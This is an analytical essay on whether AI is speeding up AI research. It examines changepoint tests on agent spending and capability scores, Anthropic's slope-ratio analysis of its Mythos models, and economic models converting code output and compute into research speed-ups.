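Outliers distort the estimated slope change most at the end of a series, because the latest reading has the most weight. Suppose the trend hasn't changed, but the fifth month's reading is three standard deviations high because someone ran a huge batch job. Even if the other four readings are exactly on the old path, the estimated slope change is 0.041, nearly as large as the real one in the example, and z is 2.02. Waiting another month or using a fitting method that gives less weight to extreme readings would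 help. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the Bayesian method to account for outliers.

Fitting a bent line gives a date for the bend even when the series curved gradually. For example, if one team's agent use grows 5% a month and another's grows 20%, their combined use speeds up smoothly. A bent line would still put a changepoint somewhere in the series, and someone would probably find an event to explain it. Fitting a smooth curve as well guards against this. If the curve fits about as well as the bent line, the data don't support any particular date.

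Testing many metrics raises the chance of a false alarm, just as searching many dates does. If a company ran a test at the 5% level on each of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed, and the metrics' errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 51%. Dividing the 5% among the 14 tests keeps the overall chance to at most 5%, but it raises the threshold for each test from 2 to 2.9 standard errors, which delays detection.

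Some of the searching is harder to count, because an analyst may try the median and the 90th percentile, two starting dates, and data with and without an unusual week, then publish the version with the clearest bend. One safeguard is to report every version. Epoch AI prepared the data for each metric in four ways when it tested whether capability scores had accelerated. For example, one version kept only models that set a new record, and another kept only the main releases from three large companies.

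A change in trend is hardest to detect when the metric has no fixed trend to return to. In a random walk, each month's shock stays in the series permanently. If a metric grows 10% a month on average, with permanent monthly shocks of about 10%, it will typically be 22% off its expected path after five months. A shift from 10% to 15% growth moves the metric by the same amount in that time. Even if the analyst knows the old growth rate and the date of the shift, a test that allows for permanent shocks of this size takes 21 months to reach a z of 2.

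The opposite mistake is to classify a series as a random walk when it actually follows a stable trend with a single break, and Perron showed in 1989 that standard tests tend to do this. After allowing for one break, at the crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973, Perron concluded that most of the American economic series in an influential earlier study were not random walks. Critics objected that Perron had chosen those dates knowing the history. In 1992 Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews estimated the break date from the data instead, used correspondingly stricter thresholds, and found weaker evidence against random walks. These economists had decades of data, while most AI companies' metrics go back a year or two.

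### The bend in OpenAI's agent spending

Emberson and Yafah Edelman used fits of this kind to estimate that agent spending by OpenAI's researchers was doubling about every month. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* dates the estimate to October 5, 2026, a month after OpenAI released its spending chart.

Doubling every month is a slope of 0.69 in logs, more than fifteen times the slope change in the example. With monthly noise of 0.15, a move from a flat line to that slope would give a z of 4.6 after one month. Ordinary fluctuations couldn't plausibly explain the climb in the chart, so noise is not the main difficulty here.

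The doubling time is much less certain, because it depends on where the last segment begins. Willison's readings from the chart are good enough for a rough comparison. From late July to late August, median spending rose from about $160 to $600 a day, doubling about every two weeks. Measured from early June, when the median was about $150, spending doubled about every six weeks. The estimated doubling time of a month lies between the two.

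A short final segment makes the slope imprecise even if the start date is right. Suppose the segment has five weekly readings, with independent noise of 0.15, and the fitted line doubles every month. The 95% range for the doubling time would run from under three weeks to almost eleven. Persistent noise or an uncertain start date would widen it.

It is also unclear whether monthly doubling was an acceleration. Between April and June the median had already tripled, doubling every five or six weeks. The later growth is a sharp upward bend from the flat weeks of early summer, but it is only slightly faster than the growth in spring. From April to October the median rose 48-fold, a little less than a doubling each month. The flat weeks may have been a pause in a steady exponential rise, in which case the July bend was mostly a recovery.

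New data are a better test than any refinement of the fit. If the median had kept doubling every month from $600 in mid-August, it would have reached $2,400 in mid-October. That is the October median OpenAI reported in November, so the estimate predicted the next two months well. But growth was faster in the first month than in the second, so the data also fit a surge that was starting to fade.

Such surges have happened before when a product became good enough for a new group of users. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT launched, and threefold in 2024. Agent spending could follow the same course as more researchers become heavy users. Spending is also hard to convert into an amount of work done, because the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over three years (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

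The fit is therefore good evidence that spending on agents rose very fast after July, but not that this growth will continue. If median spending kept doubling every month, it would reach almost $10 million per researcher per day by October 2027.

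## Looking for a bend in AI capability scores

If AI speeds up AI research, models should eventually improve faster too. Capability scores are therefore a better place to look for an acceleration than agent spending, which can double even when research makes no progress. But it is hard to find a score that covers enough years. Most benchmarks are useful only briefly, because at first every model fails nearly all the questions and before long every good model passes.

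### How the index joins many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by placing old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and α sets how quickly scores rise above that as models improve.

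We can compare two models that never took the same benchmark through other models that took both of their benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark, model B scores 50% on a new one, and the two benchmarks have the same slope. If a third model scores 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one, its capability is halfway between A's and B's. Ho and colleagues fitted every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

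Only differences on the scale are meaningful, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

A single number can't describe everything a model does. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fall short on GeoBench, which uses images. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would double its weight.

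METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a task takes skilled people. METR times them on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The choice of success rate makes a large difference. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%.

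The two measures mostly agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. On their fitted line, the horizon doubles with about every 4.5-point increase in the ECI. So when the ECI rises in a straight line, the length of tasks that models can do grows at a steady exponential rate, and a bend in one measure should show up in the other.

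### The faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI looked for a bend in the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the change, fitting two lines that met at each one. The best fit put the change on April 8, 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85. Resampling the data gave a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

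That analysis compared the two lines only with a single straight line. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight shapes, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each shape to the early data and measured how well it predicted the next six months. For the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of math benchmarks, the best choice was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

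A fourth index, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no bend. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a bend would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train on the results, so the acceleration may be smaller in other fields.

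Progress on the index nearly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time that companies adopted a new way of training models, so a slope ratio close to 2 doesn't by itself indicate that AI is doing the research.

Using data through September 1, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Claude Fable 5 held the record of 162.5, set on June 9, while the trend line had reached 165 by the end of August. Twelve weeks without a new record isn't alarming, since more than three months passed between the records of December 2024 and March 2025.

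Progress along this trend has been uneven enough to support almost any story:

| From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | o3, April 2025 | 17.6 |
| o3, April 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 18.2 |

The longer record shows that progress returned to its early 2025 pace. Comparing only the last two periods would miss this and show only that progress became 2.7 times as fast.

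METR's time horizon is little help in checking the most recent months. METR tested Mythos 5, Fable 5's twin, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

In April 2026 Anthropic began publishing a slope ratio for its own models, in the system card (the technical report released with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic first fits its own version of the index, the AECI, to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's data, but most of the benchmarks are internal. Because few models have scores on both internal and public benchmarks, AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

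Anthropic then keeps only its models that set a new company record, each at its best setting. It places a changepoint at one of the three models before the newest, fits a line to each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the changepoint. With the changepoint at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the changepoint at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slope is nearly the same in both cases, so nearly all the difference between the ratios comes from the later slope, and in the second case only one model follows the changepoint.

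Suppose the old trend is 14 points a year, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 lie exactly on it, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. In this simplified example, any apparent acceleration comes from Mythos Preview alone.

| Changepoint | Change to the data | Later slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | None | 26 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | None | 49 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview scores 2.7 points lower | 33 | 2.3 |
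| Opus 4.6 | Same score, announced a month later | 33 | 2.3 |

A score 2.7 points lower would still fall within the 95% interval that Anthropic later gave for this model. The date is just as debatable, because Anthropic's staff had an early version on February 24, the company announced the model on April 7, and the general public never got it.

Mythos Preview's capability estimate is uncertain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, small differences in benchmark score imply large differences in capability, so going from 95% to 97% counts for more than going from 50% to 60% on the same benchmark. A few faulty questions can therefore shift the estimate. Anthropic refitted the index as of each past release date to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

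Anthropic's test closely follows one that Ho and colleagues tried on simulated data. With moderate noise, their version detected a doubled pace within two or three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the test always caught it, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations to examine more closely, and a ratio based on one new model should carry no more weight than such a flag.

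### What the next models showed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the earlier trend on the AECI, within the error bars, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. This showed that the Opus line hadn't sped up, but it was weak evidence against an acceleration because a model released so soon afterward could hardly have benefited much from Mythos Preview's help with research.

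Mythos 5, which Anthropic released publicly in June as Fable 5 with added safeguards, was a better test. Anthropic reasoned that if gains had begun to compound, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend than Mythos Preview was. It was about the same distance above. In September Anthropic reported the same for Mythos 5.1 and concluded that Mythos Preview had raised the trend line once without making it steeper.

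| Fit | Model | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

Anthropic refits the whole index for each card, which lowered Mythos 5's score by almost two points between June and September. Comparing Mythos 5's June score with Mythos 5.1's September score would therefore give a gain of only 0.7 points, whereas comparing both models' September scores gives a gain of 2.5.

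The gains within each fit support Anthropic's reading. The score rose 2.4 points in the nine weeks from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, or about 14 points a year. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, it rose 8 to 11 points a year, depending on the exact date in September. If the pace had doubled to 28 points a year in April, the two gains would have totaled 11 to 14 points instead of about 5. The shortfall is roughly as large as the upward uncertainty in Mythos 5.1's score, so a sustained doubling looks unlikely in these data but can't be ruled out.

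The bend in the scores of Anthropic's released models did not last through September. Scores jumped, then went back to rising at about their earlier rate. This seems to conflict with METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace had about doubled in a year, but a one-time jump could explain part of that doubling. The trend adds 13.6 points in a year, so an extra 5.8 makes that year's gain 1.4 times as large as usual. The rest of the doubling would have to come from Anthropic's unreleased internal models, which this trend line leaves out.

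OpenAI's November report also uses the company's own capability index, the "OpenAI ECI". A company can include unreleased models and private tests in its own index, which may make the index more sensitive to a recent acceleration, but outsiders can't recalculate it.

### What could have caused the jump

Chance alone is now a poor explanation for Mythos Preview's score. If the score had been luck, the next model's score should have fallen back toward the old trend line, but Mythos 5 and 5.1 stayed above it by similar margins. However, the three models share many benchmarks, so if the choice of benchmarks inflates one model's score, it probably inflates all three.

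Todd suggested in the spring that Anthropic might simply have been catching up, and the public ECI supports this. The table compares several Claude models with Epoch AI's trend for record-setting models from all companies.

| Model | Release | Public ECI | Trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | −4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | −2.2 |
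| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | −3.9 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 |

From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, Anthropic's best public score rose 23 points a year, while the industry trend rose 14. An analyst with only Anthropic's data would have seen an acceleration, without knowing that Anthropic had been behind the industry and caught up. Comparing the two trends doesn't explain how it caught up.

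An unusually large training run could explain the jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times as large. Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with training compute within three families of Meta's Llama models. By those estimates, five times the compute adds roughly 5 to 8 ECI points, which is about the size of the jump. This is a rough comparison, because a model five times as large may use more than five times the compute, and Claude's capability may scale differently from Llama's. A large run would also explain why later models' scores rose parallel to the old trend line, since the company can't multiply its compute by five every few months.

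The Opus line was still on the old trend in April, but by July Opus 5 had overtaken Mythos 5 on the AECI, which fits this explanation less well. Either Anthropic found other improvements or it used its larger models to train the smaller ones.

The mix of benchmarks could also exaggerate a jump. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top of the range. Outsiders converted Mythos Preview's score to the public scale and got about 161, which is within the range of 157 to 164 that Epoch AI's trend gives for a new record that week. But they started from Anthropic's own scores, so the result isn't an independent measurement.

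Training toward the tests is harder to rule out. METR found Mythos 5.1 markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at a version of the NanoGPT task, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models on similar tasks. On an open-ended research task and a set of conceptual arguments, where judgment matters more, Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level. That fits Naam's argument that benchmark scores can rise faster than performance on messier work.

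The last candidate is AI-driven research. Anthropic interviewed the people who made the advances behind Mythos Preview and concluded that AI had not helped them much. It also followed up several early reports that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that each contribution was smaller than staff had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic has kept the details of the advances secret, and people may underrate help they have come to take for granted.

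Anthropic added that the jump could only reflect help from models that existed while it was building Mythos Preview. This is correct, so Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear in later models. Mythos 5 came out less than four months after staff first got Mythos Preview, so it could show only part of that effect. Mythos 5.1 had more time to show it but didn't depart further from the trend. A large training run by a company that had been behind accounts for both the size and the shape of the jump, so AI-driven research isn't needed to explain it.

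### What an unbent trend can rule out

Anthropic also argues that if the trend shows no acceleration in overall progress, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't causing one. A bend in the trend would still require an investigation of its cause.

This holds only if everything else that drives progress stays the same. Suppose researchers and computing power together used to add 14 points a year but now add only 10, because good ideas have become harder to find. If AI makes research 40% more productive, progress returns to 14 points a year. The slope ratio is then 1.0, even though the company's progress would be almost 30% slower without AI.

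In September, Anthropic called its internal use of recent models "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". If that is right, progress would be slower without AI, but a straight line in capability scores can't show by how much.

AI could double the pace of progress without bending the line only if progress from all other sources fell by half. Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rose by 0.55 of their units a year, of which better algorithms would have supplied about 0.3 with training compute held fixed. The estimate for algorithms is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Using the central estimate, even if training compute had stopped growing, AI would have needed to multiply the remaining progress by only about 1.8 to keep the line straight. But computing power at the leading companies has kept growing, so a hidden doubling would require a steep decline in what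 researchers achieve without AI. A hidden gain of 20% or 40% is much easier to believe.

The straight line is an estimate from a handful of models with wide error bars. Anthropic also warns that its indicators lag and would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration.

The argument works better against a feedback loop that has been running for some time. Suppose progress without AI falls by 10% a year from 14 points, while AI multiplies it by 1.1 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 2.5 in the third. Total progress is about 14, 17 and 26 points. The bend is obvious by the third year, but in the first year the decline almost exactly cancels AI's contribution. Anthropic wants its threshold for automated research to trigger early in a feedback loop, when this kind of offset can hide the loop most completely.

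## From more code to faster research

Activity counts are available sooner than capability scores, but analysts have to convert the counts into research speed. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also do work besides coding, and their experiments need computing power, which faster coding doesn't supply.

Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day writing code and four hours planning experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI made coding instant but every project still needed the same amount of other work, a day's work would take half a day. Output would double, which is the most that faster coding alone could achieve.

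In July 2026, Kwa estimated the researcher uplift implied by Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer. Uplift here means how many times faster researchers without AI would have to do everything, including thinking and meetings, to match what they achieve with it. An uplift of three is worth more than tripling the staff, because some research has to happen in sequence.

### Coding as half of the job

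Kwa starts with the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard way for economists to relate inputs to output:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

The exponent β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, the uplift is 8^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the answers people gave, so the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. At that value, each doubling of code adds 41% to output.

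The result depends heavily on β. The uplift would be 2.0 if coding took a third of the time and 4.3 if it took 70%. If AI also produced a 1.3-fold gain in the other half of the job, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Cobb-Douglas also fixes how easily code can replace other work. A more general model, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES), lets this vary:

research output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

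The elasticity σ is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace the other. At zero they are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and at one the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, and researchers divide their time to get the most output, then:

uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

rise in code = g^σ / uplift^(σ − 1)

Setting the rise in code to eight and β to 0.5 gives these results:

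| Elasticity, σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because researchers shift their time between coding and other work. When σ is 0.5, other work limits their progress, so they cut coding to 17% of their day. Producing eight times the code then requires AI to make coding 23 times as fast, and the hours saved raise their other output by two thirds. When σ is 2, code substitutes well for other work, so they spend most of the day coding. An eightfold rise in code then requires a speed-up of only 4.8, and they get less other work done.

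These effects cancel so well partly by luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the factor by which code output rose. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to the eightfold rise in code. If code had risen 20-fold, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0. The estimate will therefore become less reliable if code output keeps growing.

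If code and other work were perfect complements, code output couldn't rise eightfold. Even with instant coding, researchers could only double their other work by spending the whole day on it, so they would have no use for more than twice the code. Kwa also considers σ below 0.5 implausible, because it would require coding to speed up more than 23-fold and leave less than 17% of the day for coding. This reasoning assumes researchers write only code that is worth their time. Someone confident that code and other work are strong complements could instead conclude that much of the new code is surplus.

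### Lines that are worth less

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway script more than writing the code for a large experiment. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers originally split their coding time equally between the two, the amount of low-stakes code rises about twelvefold and the amount of high-stakes code about fourfold. The number of lines still rises eightfold, but the value of the code rises only 6.2-fold, for an uplift of 2.49. As the original share of low-stakes coding increases from 30% to 90%, the uplift falls from 2.66 to 2.33.

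AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, ten open-source developers added about 1.83 times as many lines per code change when they could use AI, with a 95% range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

Kwa doubts that length explains much more than this. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8.0 times in the one after, a 3.2-fold rise over the period. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so a switch from human to AI style can't explain much of the rise. The rise would by itself give an uplift of 1.8 in the Cobb-Douglas model. But as Kwa acknowledges, code may become more bloated when researchers no longer have time to read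 it. Anthropic could check this by having a model cut old and new code to the minimum that still works, and comparing how much it removes from each.

Some code works well but hardly matters. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. They use the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people do only because AI has made them easy. If half of Anthropic's new output were code worth 5% as much as ordinary code, the useful amount would have risen only 4.2-fold, and the uplift would be 2.05.

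*Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) explains the effect of such tasks. Suppose an engineer writes four documents and four code changes a day, each taking an hour, and AI halves the time for a code change. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. If the engineer uses the spare time to write eight code changes instead of four, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value is 41% if documents and code matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas model. These gains move further apart as the speed-up grows. If AI makes code changes five times as fast, the gain is 67% for the old day's work, 200% for the new day's work and 124% in value.

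Researchers may also code more because they enjoy it. Suppose AI makes coding 4.8 times as fast and they spend 83% of their time on it. If code can easily replace other work, this is sensible and the uplift is 2.9. If they are neglecting other work that matters as much as before, the Cobb-Douglas model gives an uplift of only about 1.7. Line counts and time records would be the same in both cases.

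Kwa concludes that Anthropic's uplift from coding agents is probably above two, with a central estimate of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds a doubling plausible but objects to drawing so strong a conclusion from one metric. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave around 2.5 times as much real code and an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also less sure than Kwa that the mix of people counted as contributors doesn't matter.

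Rush's objection is strong, because an uplift of two requires a fourfold rise in useful code, and modest discounts for length and low value could together halve the eightfold figure. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 allows a total discount of only 22%, which seems too small unless AI also helps with work other than coding. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports one member's median estimate that AI makes software engineers at leading companies twice as productive at coding. If AI only doubled the lines written per hour, code could rise at most fourfold, even if researchers gave up all other work. The eightfold rise is therefore compatible with that estimate only if many of the extra lines add little.

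### Estimating hours instead of lines

Padding should have less effect on Epoch AI's July 2026 study of Codex, which estimates unaided hours of work instead of counting lines. The table gives its results by quarter. A contributor-day is one person's work on one day.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 unaided hours | At least 24 unaided hours | 90% interval for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
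| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% | 0.7–5.8% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0.3–1.8% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 4.1–6.5% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% | 6.8–9.9% |

The rise from 2% to 8% over a year understates the change, because the 2% represents just two days in the project's first weeks. Most of the increase came after the end of 2025. The share of 24-hour days rose fivefold in the first quarter of 2026, when code per person at Anthropic also more than doubled. An error limited to one company's records is therefore unlikely to explain both increases, though low-value code could have inflated both.

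No one can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so days estimated above that would be clear evidence of help from AI if the estimates were accurate. But for the typical code change, the highest of the three AI judges' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. By the lowest estimate, some of the 24-hour days might contain only about ten hours of work, which a person could do without AI. The judges agreed much more on which changes were larger, so the trend in estimated hours is more reliable than the number of hours.

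Even accurate estimates would give only an upper bound on the time AI saved. Suppose an engineer spends six hours on features that would have taken nine without AI, and two hours on a dashboard that would have taken 15. The eight-hour day then counts as 24 hours of work without AI, a threefold speedup. But nobody would have built the dashboard without AI. If the dashboard is worth only as much as one hour of ordinary work, the engineer produced ten hours' worth of value in eight, a gain of 25%.

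Epoch AI adapted its method from an earlier test by Amy Deng at METR (2026), which used 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from seven technical staff. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold on tasks people had chosen to do with the agent. A range this wide in one small organization is a reason not to apply a single factor to a whole company. The Codex contributors also build a product, so their output may not track the pace of AI research.

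### From researcher uplift to research speed-up

Researchers who work faster still have to wait for chips. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a second Cobb-Douglas formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of research = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labor is the researcher uplift, and compute is the computing power available for experiments. With compute held fixed, Kwa calculates that an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa uses this result to reconcile an uplift above two with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's progress.

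Greenblatt meant the formula to cover only algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for building models. Greenblatt estimates that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't provide. The overall speed-up is then 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5, and doubling the overall pace of progress takes an uplift of 5.3. Anthropic's safety threshold refers to overall progress, so 5.3 is the better comparison.

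Greenblatt also considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. These change the answer a great deal:

| Labor exponent | Algorithmic speed-up from an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double algorithmic progress | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.33 | 1.41 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 10 | 21 |

Anthropic appears to assume an even lower exponent. Its staff survey gave an uplift of about four, and the company said doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40. With Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training runs, this implies a labor exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this, but notes that Anthropic may not have meant the survey figure as a literal uplift.

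Spending data could narrow the range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of the spending. It cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses an exponent of about two thirds for compute, leaving one third for labor. On those figures, a tenfold uplift in labor productivity would only about double overall progress. Companies know their own spending shares, so publishing them would be an easy way to settle part of the disagreement.

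These calculations hold compute fixed to isolate AI's contribution, but Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. With an exponent of 0.45, that growth alone multiplies research effort by 1.6 each year. If compute rose eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research effort would be 5.1 times as high, but AI's help would account for only a factor of two of that increase. Progress would rise by less than effort if new ideas became harder to find.

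### How hard the compute limit is

In a Cobb-Douglas model, enough labor can always make up for a shortage of chips. If labor and compute are stronger complements than that, research speed has a ceiling that no number of AI researchers can exceed. The research group Forethought calculates such ceilings in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the CES formula with equal weights on labor and compute. The same formula gives the speed-up at any uplift:

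| Elasticity between labor and compute | Speed-up at an uplift of 2.83 | Speed-up at an uplift of 30 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.7 | 5.5 | None |

The four cases are almost indistinguishable at an uplift near today's, so an analyst can't tell from current research speed whether research would speed up greatly or plateau with a further rise in uplift.

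In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that compute readily replaces labor, with an elasticity of 2.58. But the models also grew, so an experiment near the size of the largest model became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was about zero, which means that labor can hardly replace experiments.

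The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs.

Researchers tend to see compute as the main limit. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most interviewees named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and test.

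Forethought argues that the limit is higher than it looks. More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Experiments near the size of the largest models have become scarcer over the past decade, and algorithmic progress hasn't slowed as a result. The low elasticities also come mostly from industries such as manufacturing, where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold and workers didn't become much smarter. Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which would put the limit at 32 times the current pace or higher. The point about scarcer experiments seems the most persuasive, because it is based on AI research. However, total computing power grew rapidly that decade, so this evidence doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

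### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A research speed-up leads to a lasting acceleration only if the better models it produces speed up research enough in turn. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff or computing power from outside. Their condition multiplies the links in the loop:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

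They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled. They put the last factor at 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and ECI scores. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

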